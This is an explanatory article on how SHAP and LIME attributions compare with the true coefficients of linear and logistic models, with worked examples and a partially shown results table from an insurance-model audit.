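# Whether SHAP and LIME recover the true feature importances of interpretable models, and where they fail

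## What SHAP and LIME compute, and what a true importance is

SHAP and LIME explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. Given a model and one case, such as a loan application, each method assigns numbers to the inputs, such as the applicant's income or years in a job. People read the size of a number as how much that input counted, and its sign as the direction in which it pushed the output. Both methods are post hoc, meaning that they explain a prediction afterwards by querying the finished model, without looking inside it. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) appeared in 2016, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in 2017.

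SHAP and LIME have spread well beyond computer science, so it matters a good deal whether they get the strength and direction of an input's effect right. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of either method. SHAP appeared in 94% of them and LIME in 13%. Of the 181 papers, 97.8% drew conclusions about how strongly an input mattered, and 75.4% about the direction of its effect.

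For most models, nobody can check whether a SHAP or LIME explanation is correct, because nobody has an independent account of what the model did. Interpretable models are the exception. A linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, so anyone can work out from the coefficients how it reached a prediction. An explanation taken directly from a model's own parameters or rules, like this one, is called intrinsic. A model that has one doesn't need SHAP or LIME. Lundberg and Lee (2017) make this point in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

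### Why researchers test on models that need no explaining

Researchers run SHAP and LIME on interpretable models because they can check the explanations against the models' true importances. Other ways of evaluating explanations all suffer from what Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. When an explanation scores badly, the fault may lie with the explanation or with the model, and the test can't show which.

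A common test of an explanation is to delete whatever it marks as important and check whether the model's output changes. This test can count a correct explanation as wrong, because the model may respond oddly to an altered input unlike any in its training data. For example, a model labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, and LIME marks the bird's body as the important region. If the tester blanks out the body and the model still outputs a bird, the usual scoring counts this as a failure of LIME, even though LIME may have marked the right region for the original photograph.

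Tests on artificial data have a similar weakness. The tester invents a rule that links inputs to outcomes, trains a model on the resulting data, and scores explanations against the rule. But the model may learn a different rule, as Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) explain in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanation methods. If the outcomes depend only on inputs A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, a model can predict accurately from C and D alone. An explanation that lists C and D as the important inputs would then be scored as wrong even though it describes the model correctly.

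The true feature importances of an interpretable model can be read from the model itself, so explanations can be checked against them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, did this with logistic regressions and decision trees trained to classify book and DVD reviews, each restricted to using at most ten words per prediction. LIME recovered over 90% of the words the models used. This figure is recall, which measures only how many of the right words appear in the explanation. A list with the right words in the wrong order, with the wrong weights or even with reversed signs would have scored just as well.

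If a method misreports the feature importances of a two-input formula, there is no obvious reason to trust it on a neural network. Even a method that reports them correctly may fail on a more complex model.

In these tests, a feature's "true" importance is its importance to the model, which may differ from its importance in the world. A lender's model may give weight to an input that has no effect on repayment, and a faithful explanation has to show that weight. Wang and colleagues found that 42.5% of the papers they reviewed treated explanations of a model as evidence about how the inputs relate to real outcomes. This mistake is separate from any error in the explanation itself, so a perfect explanation method would not prevent it.

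### What SHAP computes

SHAP is based on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and its output as the winnings.

Take a lender that scores applicants by a simple rule:

score = 2 × (years in current job) + 1 × (years as a customer)

One applicant has 3 years in the job and 5 years as a customer, and scores 11. The average applicant has 4 years in the job and 1 year as a customer, and the average score is 9. The first applicant scores 2 points above average, and SHAP divides those 2 points between the two inputs.

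To do so, SHAP needs an output for an applicant when only some inputs are known. A linear formula needs a value for every input, so SHAP takes the missing values from background data, a sample of cases that the user supplies. It keeps the known inputs at the applicant's values, fills in the missing ones from each background case in turn, and averages the outputs. This average is v(S), where S is the set of known inputs. With nothing known, v is the average score, 9. Adding the applicant's 3 job years lowers it to 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, a change of −2. Then adding the 5 customer years raises it to 11, a change of +4. In the opposite order, the customer years raise the score from 9 to 13 and the job years lower it to 11, so the changes are again +4 and −2.

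In general the change depends on the order, so the Shapley value of an input averages its change over all orders in which the inputs can be revealed. For input i among M inputs,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change from revealing i once the inputs in S are known.

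Along any single order the changes lead from v with nothing known to v with everything known, which is the model's actual output. Averaging over orders preserves that total. Hence SHAP's additivity:

model output = base value + sum of the SHAP values

where the base value is the average output over the background data. In the example, 9 − 2 + 4 = 11. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They combine it with two further conditions. An absent input must get zero, and an input must not lose credit when the model changes so that the input adds as much as before or more. They prove that only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

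Shapley values are unique only for a given v. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) points out that different choices of v produce different Shapley values for the same prediction. The procedure described here, which fills in absent inputs regardless of the known ones, is marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP instead fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones, and the two give different results when inputs are correlated.

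For a linear model, marginal SHAP reduces to a one-line formula. Let wᵢ be the coefficient of input i, xᵢ its value in the case at hand, and aᵢ its average in the background data. Before anyone reveals input i, it adds wᵢaᵢ to v on average. Afterwards it adds wᵢxᵢ. Every other term is the same before and after and cancels out. The change is therefore wᵢxᵢ − wᵢaᵢ whatever the set S, the weights in the Shapley formula add up to 1, and

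φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − aᵢ)

or in words, the coefficient times the distance from the average. For the applicant this gives 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 and 1 × (5 − 1) = +4, as before. Lundberg and Lee credit the result to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Their own statement of it contains a slip: it gives the model's constant term as the base value. The lender's rule has a constant of zero, and 0 − 2 + 4 makes 2, not 11. Additivity requires the average output, 9.

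The formula also shows how much the attributions depend on the background data. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with its established customers, who average 2 years in the job and 5 years with the lender. Their average score is also 9 and the applicant's prediction is still 11, so there are still 2 points to divide. But now job years get 2 × (3 − 2) = +2 and customer years get 0. Job years counted against the applicant before and now account for the whole advantage, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

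With two inputs there are only four sets of known inputs to evaluate, but the number doubles with each additional input and exceeds 8 million at 23 inputs. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works for any model, therefore evaluates only a sample of the sets and estimates all the Shapley values together with a weighted regression. The regression gives the most weight to sets in which almost none or almost all of the inputs are known. When the sample is small, the estimates can differ from the exact Shapley values.

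### What LIME computes

LIME starts from a different idea. A complicated model may look roughly straight if one examines a small enough patch of it, so LIME fits a simple model to the patch around the case. Ribeiro and colleagues set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Run the original model on each copy and record its output.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original case, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
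4. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, so that errors on close copies cost more than errors on distant ones.

The coefficients of the fitted model are the explanation. To keep the explanation short, LIME usually limits the fit to a fixed number of inputs, ten in the LIME paper's tests, and leaves out the rest.

LIME and KernelSHAP both run a weighted regression on altered cases. Lundberg and Lee show that one choice of weights makes this regression return Shapley values, and KernelSHAP uses those weights. LIME's weights are chosen by judgement and don't produce Shapley values, so its numbers are not guaranteed to add up to the model's output.

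What a LIME number means depends on how LIME alters the case. If it varies the numerical inputs directly, then on the lender's rule every copy lies exactly on a flat plane, and a fit with no limit or penalty returns the coefficients themselves, 2 and 1. For text, LIME deletes words. Imagine the same rule applied to word counts, with one word occurring 3 times in a document and another occurring 5 times. Deleting all occurrences lowers the output by 6 and by 5, and LIME returns those numbers instead. Both results are correct, and they answer different questions. (For tables of numbers the outcome also depends on how the software bins the values and how wide it makes the neighbourhood.)

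### Four candidates for the true importance

So even the lender's two-input rule has several defensible measures of how much each input matters, four of which recur in the literature. One depends on how widely the inputs vary, so suppose that job years have a standard deviation of 1 across applicants and customer years a standard deviation of 3.

| Candidate | Job years | Customer years | What the number measures |
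|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 1 | Change in the score for one more year |
| Coefficient × spread | 2 | 3 | Change in the score for a typical difference between applicants |
| Contribution from zero | 6 | 5 | Points that this applicant's years add, compared with having none |
| Contribution from the average | −2 | +4 | Points that this applicant's years add or remove, compared with the average applicant |

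The coefficient is the simplest candidate, and Agarwal and colleagues use it as the true importance in OpenXAI. But it depends on the input's units. If the lender records job tenure in months instead of years, the coefficient drops from 2 to about 0.17 and job tenure goes from the more important input to the less important one, even though every applicant's score stays the same.

Multiplying each coefficient by its input's standard deviation removes that problem, since a change of units alters the two in opposite proportions. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, get the same effect by putting all inputs on a common scale and ranking them by coefficient size. But importance then depends on the population as well as the formula. With the same formula, customer years would be nearly irrelevant in a population where everyone has been a customer for about a year.

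The other two candidates describe the particular applicant. A contribution is the amount that an input's value adds to or subtracts from one prediction, relative to a baseline. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) uses the coefficient times the value, which is the contribution measured from zero. Zero is a sensible baseline for word counts and years as a customer, but an odd one for age or blood pressure, where nobody is at zero. Measuring from the average avoids this problem, and for a linear model it is exactly what marginal SHAP computes, but it makes each person's explanation depend on who else is in the background data.

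An intrinsic explanation measured from zero therefore gives the applicant 6 points for job years and 5 for customer years, while SHAP gives −2 and +4. The two explanations differ in which input ranks first, how large both contributions are, and whether job years helped or hurt. Both are arithmetically correct, since the contributions from zero add up to 11 and SHAP's add up to the 2 points by which the applicant exceeds the average.

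Much of the published disagreement about SHAP comes from different definitions of true importance. Agarwal and colleagues ran SHAP and LIME on logistic regressions, which are linear models adapted to yes-or-no outcomes, and compared the rankings with the coefficients. A score of 1 meant the same ranking and 0 meant no relation. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit lines with 23 inputs, LIME scored 0.95 and SHAP 0.29. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, LIME scored 0.88 and SHAP 0.32.

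The same experiment included Gradient x Input, which multiplies the slope of the model's output with respect to each input by that input's value. For a logistic regression, this ranks the inputs exactly as their contributions from zero do, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues treat those contributions as the truth. Gradient x Input scored 0.29 on HELOC and 0.22 on Adult. The importances that one research group treats as correct would therefore score about as badly as SHAP did in another group's comparison with coefficients. SHAP's low scores may still include some real estimation error, but that comparison can't show whether they do.

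Agarwal and colleagues also report a check that doesn't use the coefficients. They added a little random noise to the inputs that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability moved. On HELOC, it moved by 0.076 for the inputs LIME ranked highest and 0.045 for those SHAP ranked highest. On a model of this kind, the check mostly repeats the earlier comparison and so adds little independent support for LIME, because a small change to an input shifts the linear part of the model in proportion to the coefficient, regardless of the input's value or its distance from the average.

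Standardising the inputs, a common step in preparing data, removes part of the disagreement. It means subtracting each input's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The average becomes the new zero, so the contribution measured from zero equals the contribution measured from the average. In the example, the standardised coefficients are 2 and 3, the applicant's standardised values are −1 and 4/3, and the products are −2 and +4. Two tests of SHAP against "coefficient times value" can therefore reach opposite conclusions only because one team standardised its data and the other did not. Standardising does no harm to SHAP values. SHAP's documentation page *Explaining a model that uses standardized features* computes them on standardised inputs, checks that they add up to the prediction, and then plots them, unaltered, against the original units.

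### One prediction or a whole dataset

The first two rows of the table show global importances, which are the same for every applicant, and the last two show local importances, which vary by applicant. For example, someone with no history at the lender gets a contribution for customer years of 0 when it is measured from zero and −1 when it is measured from the average, although the coefficient is still 1. Comparing a local number with a global one often causes confusion.

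Local importances can be averaged to give global ones. For a linear model, the plain average of the SHAP values over the background data is zero for every input, because the cases above the input's average cancel out those below it. The usual practice, which Wang and colleagues follow, is to average the absolute values. For a linear model, this gives the size of the coefficient times the input's mean distance from its average, which is a version of coefficient times spread that uses the mean distance instead of the standard deviation. SHAP's summary for a dataset may therefore agree well with one intrinsic measure of importance even where its values for a single applicant differ from a different intrinsic measure.

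Statisticians disagreed about how to measure global importance long before SHAP existed. One older measure, which Grömping calls level importance, multiplies the coefficient by the input's average. This gives the average case's contribution measured from zero, which under the lender's rule is 8 for job years and 1 for customer years. Another approach measures how much of the variation in the output each input accounts for. Grömping notes that there is a simple and unique way to do this when the inputs are uncorrelated. Here the variance of the score is 2² × 1² + 1² × 3² = 13, of which job years supply 4 and customer years 9. The two measures therefore rank the inputs in opposite orders for the same rule and the same applicants. When inputs are correlated, the division of variance is no longer unique, because part of the variation can't be attributed to any single input.

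### Errors, rank correlation and the scale of the output

Once a tester has chosen what counts as the true importance, an explanation can be wrong in three ways. An order error puts the inputs in the wrong ranking, which is usually based on absolute size. A magnitude error gives the wrong size for a contribution. A sign error gives the wrong direction, so that an input that lowered the output appears to have raised it. SHAP's explanation of the applicant contains all three errors if the true importance is the contribution measured from zero, but none if it is the contribution measured from the average. It makes sense to blame the method only when it fails to compute the quantity it is designed to compute, for instance because KernelSHAP took too few samples.

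Errors in order, sign and size can occur separately. Doubling every number in an explanation leaves the order and signs unchanged, and reversing the sign of one input's number leaves every size unchanged. A sign error may be the most damaging for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but many tests cannot detect it because they measure only order.

The usual measure of order is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between an input's position in the two rankings and n is the number of inputs, then, provided there are no ties,

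rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. With two inputs those are the only possible values, and in the lender's example the correlation between the SHAP ranking and the ranking by contributions from zero is −1. With three inputs, swapping two adjacent ranks gives 0.5. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer this measure because users often see only a short ranked list, and because it can compare methods whose numbers are on different scales. They concede that when many inputs hardly matter, the order of those inputs is close to random and lowers the score, even if the explanation ranks the few important inputs correctly.

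A last source of mismatch is the scale of the output. Logistic regression predicts a probability p, but the probability is not a sum of contributions. The sum appears on the log-odds scale:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.75 has log-odds of about 1.1. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues give an example of a model with a constant of 0.69 and two coefficients of 0.422. For input values of 1 and 0, the log-odds are 0.69 + 0.422, or about 1.1. Measured from a baseline of zero, the first input contributes 0.422 and the second contributes nothing, even though their coefficients are equal.

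The SHAP values change if they explain the probability of repayment instead of the score. If the lender subtracts 9 from its score and treats the result as the log-odds of repayment, the average applicant has log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The applicant with 3 job years and 5 customer years has log-odds of 2 and a probability of 0.88. On the log-odds scale, the SHAP values are still −2 for job years and +4 for customer years. On the probability scale, with the average applicant as the only background case, revealing the job years first lowers the probability by 0.38, from 0.5 to 0.12. Revealing them last lowers it by only 0.10, from 0.98 to 0.88, because the same change in log-odds changes the probability less when it is near 1. The SHAP value for job years is the average of these two changes, −0.24, and customer years get +0.62. Customer years therefore count for about 2.6 times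 as much as job years on the probability scale, compared with exactly twice as much on the log-odds scale.

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to explain the predicted probability. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues ran both SHAP and LIME on the log-odds, because the true contributions are measured in log-odds. Comparing an explanation of the probability with log-odds contributions will show magnitude errors that come from the difference in scale rather than from either method.

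## LIME on a straight-line function

With its default settings for tabular data, the standard LIME software does not return the coefficients of a straight-line function. It first sorts each input's values into ranges, then reports a comparison between ranges. Without this step, LIME should recover the coefficients, since a linear fit to any part of a straight-line function should return them.

### What the software does by default

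The documentation of the LIME package, the original Python software, lists the default settings. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the procedure in detail:

1. Cut each numerical input into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds a quarter of the training cases.
2. Create 5,000 altered copies of the case. For each input of each copy, pick one of the four bins at random, then draw a value from a bell curve fitted to the training cases in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges.
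3. Run the model on the copies and record its outputs.
4. Recode the copies. An input becomes 1 if its value lies in the same bin as the case's value, and 0 otherwise.
5. Weight each copy by exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of inputs that lie in a different bin from the case and ν is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls.
6. Fit a linear regression of the outputs on the 0s and 1s, with a ridge penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero.

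LIME runs the model on the sampled values but uses only the 0s and 1s as inputs to the regression. It then prints up to ten ranges with their regression coefficients, such as −0.17 for "x between 0.25 and 0.50".

The ridge penalty makes almost no difference here because its default strength of 1 is tiny next to 5,000 copies. Garreau and von Luxburg could not distinguish the results from those of an ordinary regression, and they had to raise the penalty to 1,000 before the coefficients visibly shrank.

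The neighbourhood is also much wider than "local" suggests. The documentation gives the default kernel width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, so a copy that lies in a different bin from the case on every input still gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy that matches on all of them. With ten inputs, only about one copy in a million matches on all ten. Distant copies are as informative as near ones on a straight line, though the width would matter a great deal on a curved function.

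### The four answers for f(x) = x

A simple example is the model f(x) = x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The slope is +1 everywhere. The quartile bins have edges at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

With a single input, step 6 is a regression on one variable that is either 0 or 1, so its coefficient is the average output inside the case's bin minus the average output outside it. For a case in the lowest bin, the average inside is 0.125. The other three bins average 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the average outside is 0.625 and LIME's coefficient is 0.125 − 0.625 = −0.5.

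| Case's bin | Average output inside | Average output outside | LIME's coefficient | SHAP values of cases in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.5 | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.542 | −0.167 | −0.25 to 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.458 | +0.167 | 0 to +0.25 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | +0.5 | +0.25 to +0.5 |

None of LIME's four numbers equals the slope, and two have the opposite sign, so a test that compared LIME's signs with the slope's would count LIME as wrong in half of all cases. Yet each number correctly describes how the output in its bin compares with the output in the other bins.

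### The formula for any linear function

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the same thing happens with any number of inputs. For a linear model with coefficient wⱼ on input j and p bins per input, LIME's coefficient settles, as the number of copies grows, at

βⱼ = wⱼ × (1/(p − 1)) × Σ (m* − m_b)

where m_b is the average sampled value in bin b, m* is the average in the case's own bin, and the sum runs over all bins. The proof leaves out the ridge penalty.

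Their paper describes LIME's explanations of linear models as proportional to the true coefficients. This is correct for each input separately, since doubling wⱼ doubles βⱼ. But the multiplier depends on which of an input's bins the case falls in, so it differs between inputs, and it is negative for cases in the lower bins. LIME can therefore rank the inputs differently from the true coefficients or give an input the opposite sign.

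A little algebra shows what the multiplier is. It equals p/(p − 1) times the distance from the average of all the bins to the average of the case's bin. With four bins,

βⱼ = wⱼ × 4/3 × (average of the case's bin − overall average)

On a linear function, marginal SHAP gives wⱼ times the case's value minus the average, (xⱼ − average). Default LIME is a coarse version of SHAP that replaces the case's value with the average of its bin and multiplies the result by 4/3.

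The lender's rule from the previous section, which adds 2 points for each year in the job, shows the effect. Suppose job years are spread evenly between about 2.3 and 5.7, which gives the average of 4 and standard deviation of 1 used there. The applicant with 3 years falls in the lowest bin, whose average is 2.7, so LIME gives job years 2 × 4/3 × (2.7 − 4), or about −3.5, while SHAP gives −2. For someone with 2.5 years, LIME still gives about −3.5, but SHAP gives −3.

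Garreau and von Luxburg point out that LIME gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two cases that share all their bins. On f(x) = x, the fitted regression therefore predicts 0.375 for every case between 0.25 and 0.5. The explanation jumps at the bin edge, from −0.167 at x = 0.49 to +0.167 at x = 0.51, although the output rises by only 0.02.

This coarseness can make LIME rank two inputs in the wrong order under all four candidate definitions of true importance. Consider f = 1.2x₁ + x₂, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a case at x₁ = 0.74 and x₂ = 0.76. The first input has the larger coefficient, the larger product of coefficient and spread, the larger contribution from zero (0.89 against 0.76) and the larger contribution from the average (0.29 against 0.26). LIME nevertheless gives 0.2 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, because the two values lie on either side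 of a bin edge.

LIME's coefficients also depend on the number of bins. With five bins on f(x) = x, the function averages 0.5 both in the middle bin and across the other four, so LIME's coefficient for a case in the middle bin is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this on a linear model with ten inputs. When they went from four bins to five for the same case near the centre of the data, all ten coefficients became nearly zero. They regard this as a defect because changing the bins should not make an input that the model uses seem irrelevant.

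LIME does better on inputs that the model ignores. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that these inputs get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and their proof also covers non-linear models. They checked this on a wine-quality model that ignored six of its inputs, and all six coefficients scattered around zero. So if LIME gives an input to a linear function a coefficient well away from zero, the function uses that input. But an input that the function uses can also get a coefficient near zero, as the five-bin example shows.

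### When the kernel width matters

On a linear function with the default weights, LIME's kernel width has no effect. Changing it multiplies the weight of every copy outside the case's bin by the same factor, so the average outside the bin stays the same. Kernel width has a bad reputation among LIME's users, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists it among the method's weaknesses, especially when there are many inputs.

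The well-known result that a bad width can make an important input disappear comes from a modified LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, their earlier analysis, weighted each copy by the distance between its actual values and the case's, instead of by counting bins. Their formula for a linear model is

βⱼ = −wⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of copies in the case's bin, and θⱼ depends on how far that bin lies from the weighted average of the copies. The expression equals wⱼ times a difference, the weighted average value inside the bin minus the weighted average outside it. This is the same comparison as before, except that copies just outside the bin now count for more than distant ones, so the outside average changes with the width.

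As the kernel width shrinks, the weighted average of all the copies moves from the average of the data towards the case. If it passes the middle of the case's bin on the way, the copies inside and outside the bin have the same weighted average at that point, so LIME's coefficient is zero however large wⱼ is. Shrinking the width further reverses the coefficient's sign.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further inputs that had no effect on the function. At a width of 1, LIME returned 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, a nearly threefold difference in size between two inputs whose true coefficients are equally large. It correctly gave the other eight inputs zero. At a width of 0.53, the explanation still included x₁ but not x₂.

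This problem does not arise when someone runs the package unchanged on a linear model. On a non-linear model, the width matters even with the default weights. In a later analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a wine-quality model and found that the coefficient of one input changed sign. They also found that every coefficient tends to zero as the width approaches zero. They advise keeping the width large and consider the default satisfactory.

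### Turning binning off

Setting discretize_continuous to False turns off the bins. The software then draws each input from a bell curve centred on its average in the training data, and runs the regression on the values themselves, scaled by their standard deviations. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that each coefficient is then a slope per standard deviation.

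On f(x) = x, the standard deviation of x is 0.289, and LIME returns 0.289 with the right sign for every case. On the lender's rule, it returns 2 for job years and 3 for customer years, which is each feature's coefficient times its standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviations recovers the coefficients, 2 and 1. Apart from slight shrinkage from the regularization penalty, the fit is exact, so the kernel width and random sampling don't affect the result.

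On the same model, LIME with bins gives a rough estimate of the input's contribution relative to the average, while LIME without bins gives the coefficient times the input's spread. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest more bins, or none, for users who care about the exact value of an input, but on a linear function these two options give different results. For x = 0.45, LIME gives −0.167 with four bins and −0.056 with ten, and it approaches the SHAP value of −0.05 as the bins get finer. With no bins, it gives +0.289.

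Leaving the bins on may be better when the model is not linear. Patel used LIME to explain the predictions of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, for 120 people in the Adult income data. The median R², the share of the variation in the forest's outputs that LIME's regression accounted for, was 0.545 without bins and 0.62 with them. Forests produce step-like outputs, which bins can follow more closely than a straight line can. R² does not measure whether an explanation is right, and Patel warns against using it for that purpose.

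Published results for "LIME" often come from different procedures. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, describe a version of LIME that scatters its copies around the case, which the Python package does only with a non-default setting. The R version distributed by tidymodels also makes 5,000 copies, but by default it measures closeness by Gower distance, which is designed for mixtures of numbers and categories. A test that doesn't report its settings can't be compared with the formulas above.

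### How much LIME varies between runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same case give slightly different coefficients. On f(x) = x with the default settings, the coefficient's standard deviation across runs is about 0.005, which is small next to 0.167 or 0.5. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so using four times as many copies halves it. The noise can still swap the ranking of two inputs whose coefficients are nearly equal, or change which inputs appear on a short list.

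Amparore and colleagues measured how often the list changes. They took 100 cases from each of four datasets, trained six kinds of model, and explained every case 50 times. They compared lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of four inputs that share three score 3/5, or 0.6. On a dataset that predicts drug use from ten inputs, LIME was highly stable only for the linear and logistic models, and more so when the lists were longer. SHAP was perfectly stable there, because with ten inputs the software can evaluate every set of known inputs. On the three larger datasets, with 15 to 279 inputs, SHAP also had to sample, and Amparore and colleagues concluded that in general it is no more stable than LIME.

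In Patel's more recent figures, SHAP is more consistent between runs than LIME. With binning off, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, although for both methods the median pair of runs agreed on the top three inputs. Part of LIME's extra noise may be due to its smaller sample. LIME used 5,000 copies, while KernelSHAP used 1,500 sets of known inputs and averaged each over 40 background cases, for a total of about 60,000 altered cases.

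Several variants of LIME aim to remove the variation between runs. *ITL-LIME* (2025) replaces the random copies with real cases, taken partly from a related dataset. In one of its tests, on a neural network, the Jaccard similarity between the inputs selected in repeated runs was 0.79 for standard LIME, 0.91 for US-LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME, and 1.00 for both ITL-LIME and D-LIME, an existing method that also uses real cases.

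A perfect stability score is easy to achieve. A method with no random step always gives the same explanation for the same input, and users of standard LIME can get the same effect by setting the package's random seed option. As Patel notes, a method that returned the same answer for every input would also be perfectly stable. Even if LIME with bins were perfectly repeatable, its explanation would still jump at each bin edge.

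*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) addresses the poor fit of a straight line to a complicated model. It replaces LIME's linear regression with a neural decision tree, which has smooth splits, and tests this on neural networks trained on eight datasets. It finds that linear fits are stable but too simple, that more flexible models fit better but can vary more between runs, and that neural decision trees fall in between. A neural decision tree can't improve the fit to a model that is already linear, because LIME without bins fits that model exactly.

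### A comparison that readers take for a slope

The defence of default LIME is that its output is a correct comparison between ranges of a feature. It prints a range and, beside it, a number comparing the model's average output in that range with the average elsewhere. On f(x) = x, the average output for x between 0.25 and 0.5 is 0.167 lower than the average elsewhere. A rejected applicant can therefore use LIME to learn how people in their income band fare under the model compared with everyone else.

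The criticism of default LIME is that people use its number to infer the direction of an input's effect, which it can't support even for a straight line. Most of the papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed drew conclusions about direction. For example, LIME returns −0.167 for both f(x) = x at x = 0.4 and g(x) = 1 − x at x = 0.6. Raising x increases the first function's output and decreases the second's, but neither the number nor the range printed beside it shows the direction.

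SHAP has the same limitation, since it gives −0.1 in both cases. But for a linear model, the user can recover the slope by dividing the SHAP value by the difference between the case's value and the average. Amparore and colleagues do this to test whether explanations show how to change a prediction. They use the explanation to calculate the smallest change to the inputs that should bring a case to the boundary between two predicted classes, then check how close the model's output comes to that boundary. On the drug data, LIME and SHAP both did well on the linear and logistic models, though LIME needed to include more inputs than SHAP to do so consistently. Both did poorly on neural networks.

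Dividing binned LIME's coefficient by 4/3 of the distance between the bin's average and the overall average also recovers the slope. The printed explanation shows the bin's edges but neither average, so a reader who has only the explanation can't do the division. The criticism therefore seems right about how people use default LIME, though the defence correctly describes what it computes. Turning the bins off is the better option for anyone who wants slopes.

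## An insurance model with separate coefficients for each region

In *A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models Using Explainability Methods*, Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal (2022) ran SHAP and LIME on a logistic regression fitted to health-insurance records. They concluded that both methods get the order and size of contributions wrong, and sometimes the sign. Because the model's coefficients are visible, it should be possible to work out where the errors come from. The published numbers rule out several explanations but don't show which one is correct.

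### The model

The data cover 1,338 people, whose records are simulated from US Census Bureau statistics, according to RDocumentation's *insurance*, a description of the dataset for R users. Simulated records are fine here because the test concerns what the model does with its inputs. The model uses age, body mass index (BMI) and number of children to predict whether a person's insurance claim exceeds $6,000.

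It is a multilevel model, meaning a regression for data that fall into groups, in this case four US regions. A single regression for everyone would ignore regional differences, and four separate regressions would each have only a fraction of the data. A multilevel model is a compromise. Each region has its own coefficients, but the model assumes that they all come from one bell-curve distribution, so a region with little data gets coefficients close to the overall average. As Bhaumik and Dey (2023), in *An Audit Framework for Technical Assessment of Binary Classifiers*, explain, such a model can vary the constant term by group, the coefficients on the inputs, or both. The insurance model varies the constant and the coefficients for age and BMI, and uses one coefficient for children everywhere:

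log-odds = α[region] + β₁[region] × age + β₂[region] × BMI + β₃ × children

Within any one region, this is an ordinary logistic regression with three inputs, and a straight-line function on the log-odds scale.

The paper's fairness check gives a rough lower bound on the age coefficient in the northwest. It compares two women from that region, aged 30 and 35, who both have a BMI of 30 and two children. Their predicted probabilities differ by 0.18. Five years can change a logistic probability that much only if the age coefficient is at least about 0.15 in log-odds per year.

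Bhaumik and colleagues explain each prediction with three contributions, so region gets none. If region were an input, the regions' separate age coefficients would count as interactions between region and age. *B-SLIM* (2026), a model of how a treatment's effect varies between people, includes a formula for Shapley values in a linear model with interactions. The formula splits each interaction equally between the two inputs. *Model-Agnostic Influential Outlier Detection for Mixed Effects and Multi-Level Models* (2026) keeps separate SHAP values for individual-level and group-level inputs.

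### Three scores for an explanation

Bhaumik and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME with an intrinsic explanation based on the coefficients. They scored each explanation in three ways:

- Order: the rank correlation between the two explanations, with inputs ranked by the size of their contributions.
- Unexplained probability: the gap between the probability from the intrinsic explanation, which is the model's own prediction, and the probability from SHAP or LIME.
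- Wrong signs: the percentage of inputs to which SHAP or LIME gives the opposite sign from the intrinsic explanation.

For each region, they averaged the scores over 50 people drawn at random from the training data, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten repeats.

| Region | SHAP: order | SHAP: unexplained probability | SHAP: wrong signs | LIME: order | LIME: unexplained probability | LIME: wrong signs |
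|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 9.2% ± 1.7 | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.006 | 61% ± 3.8 |
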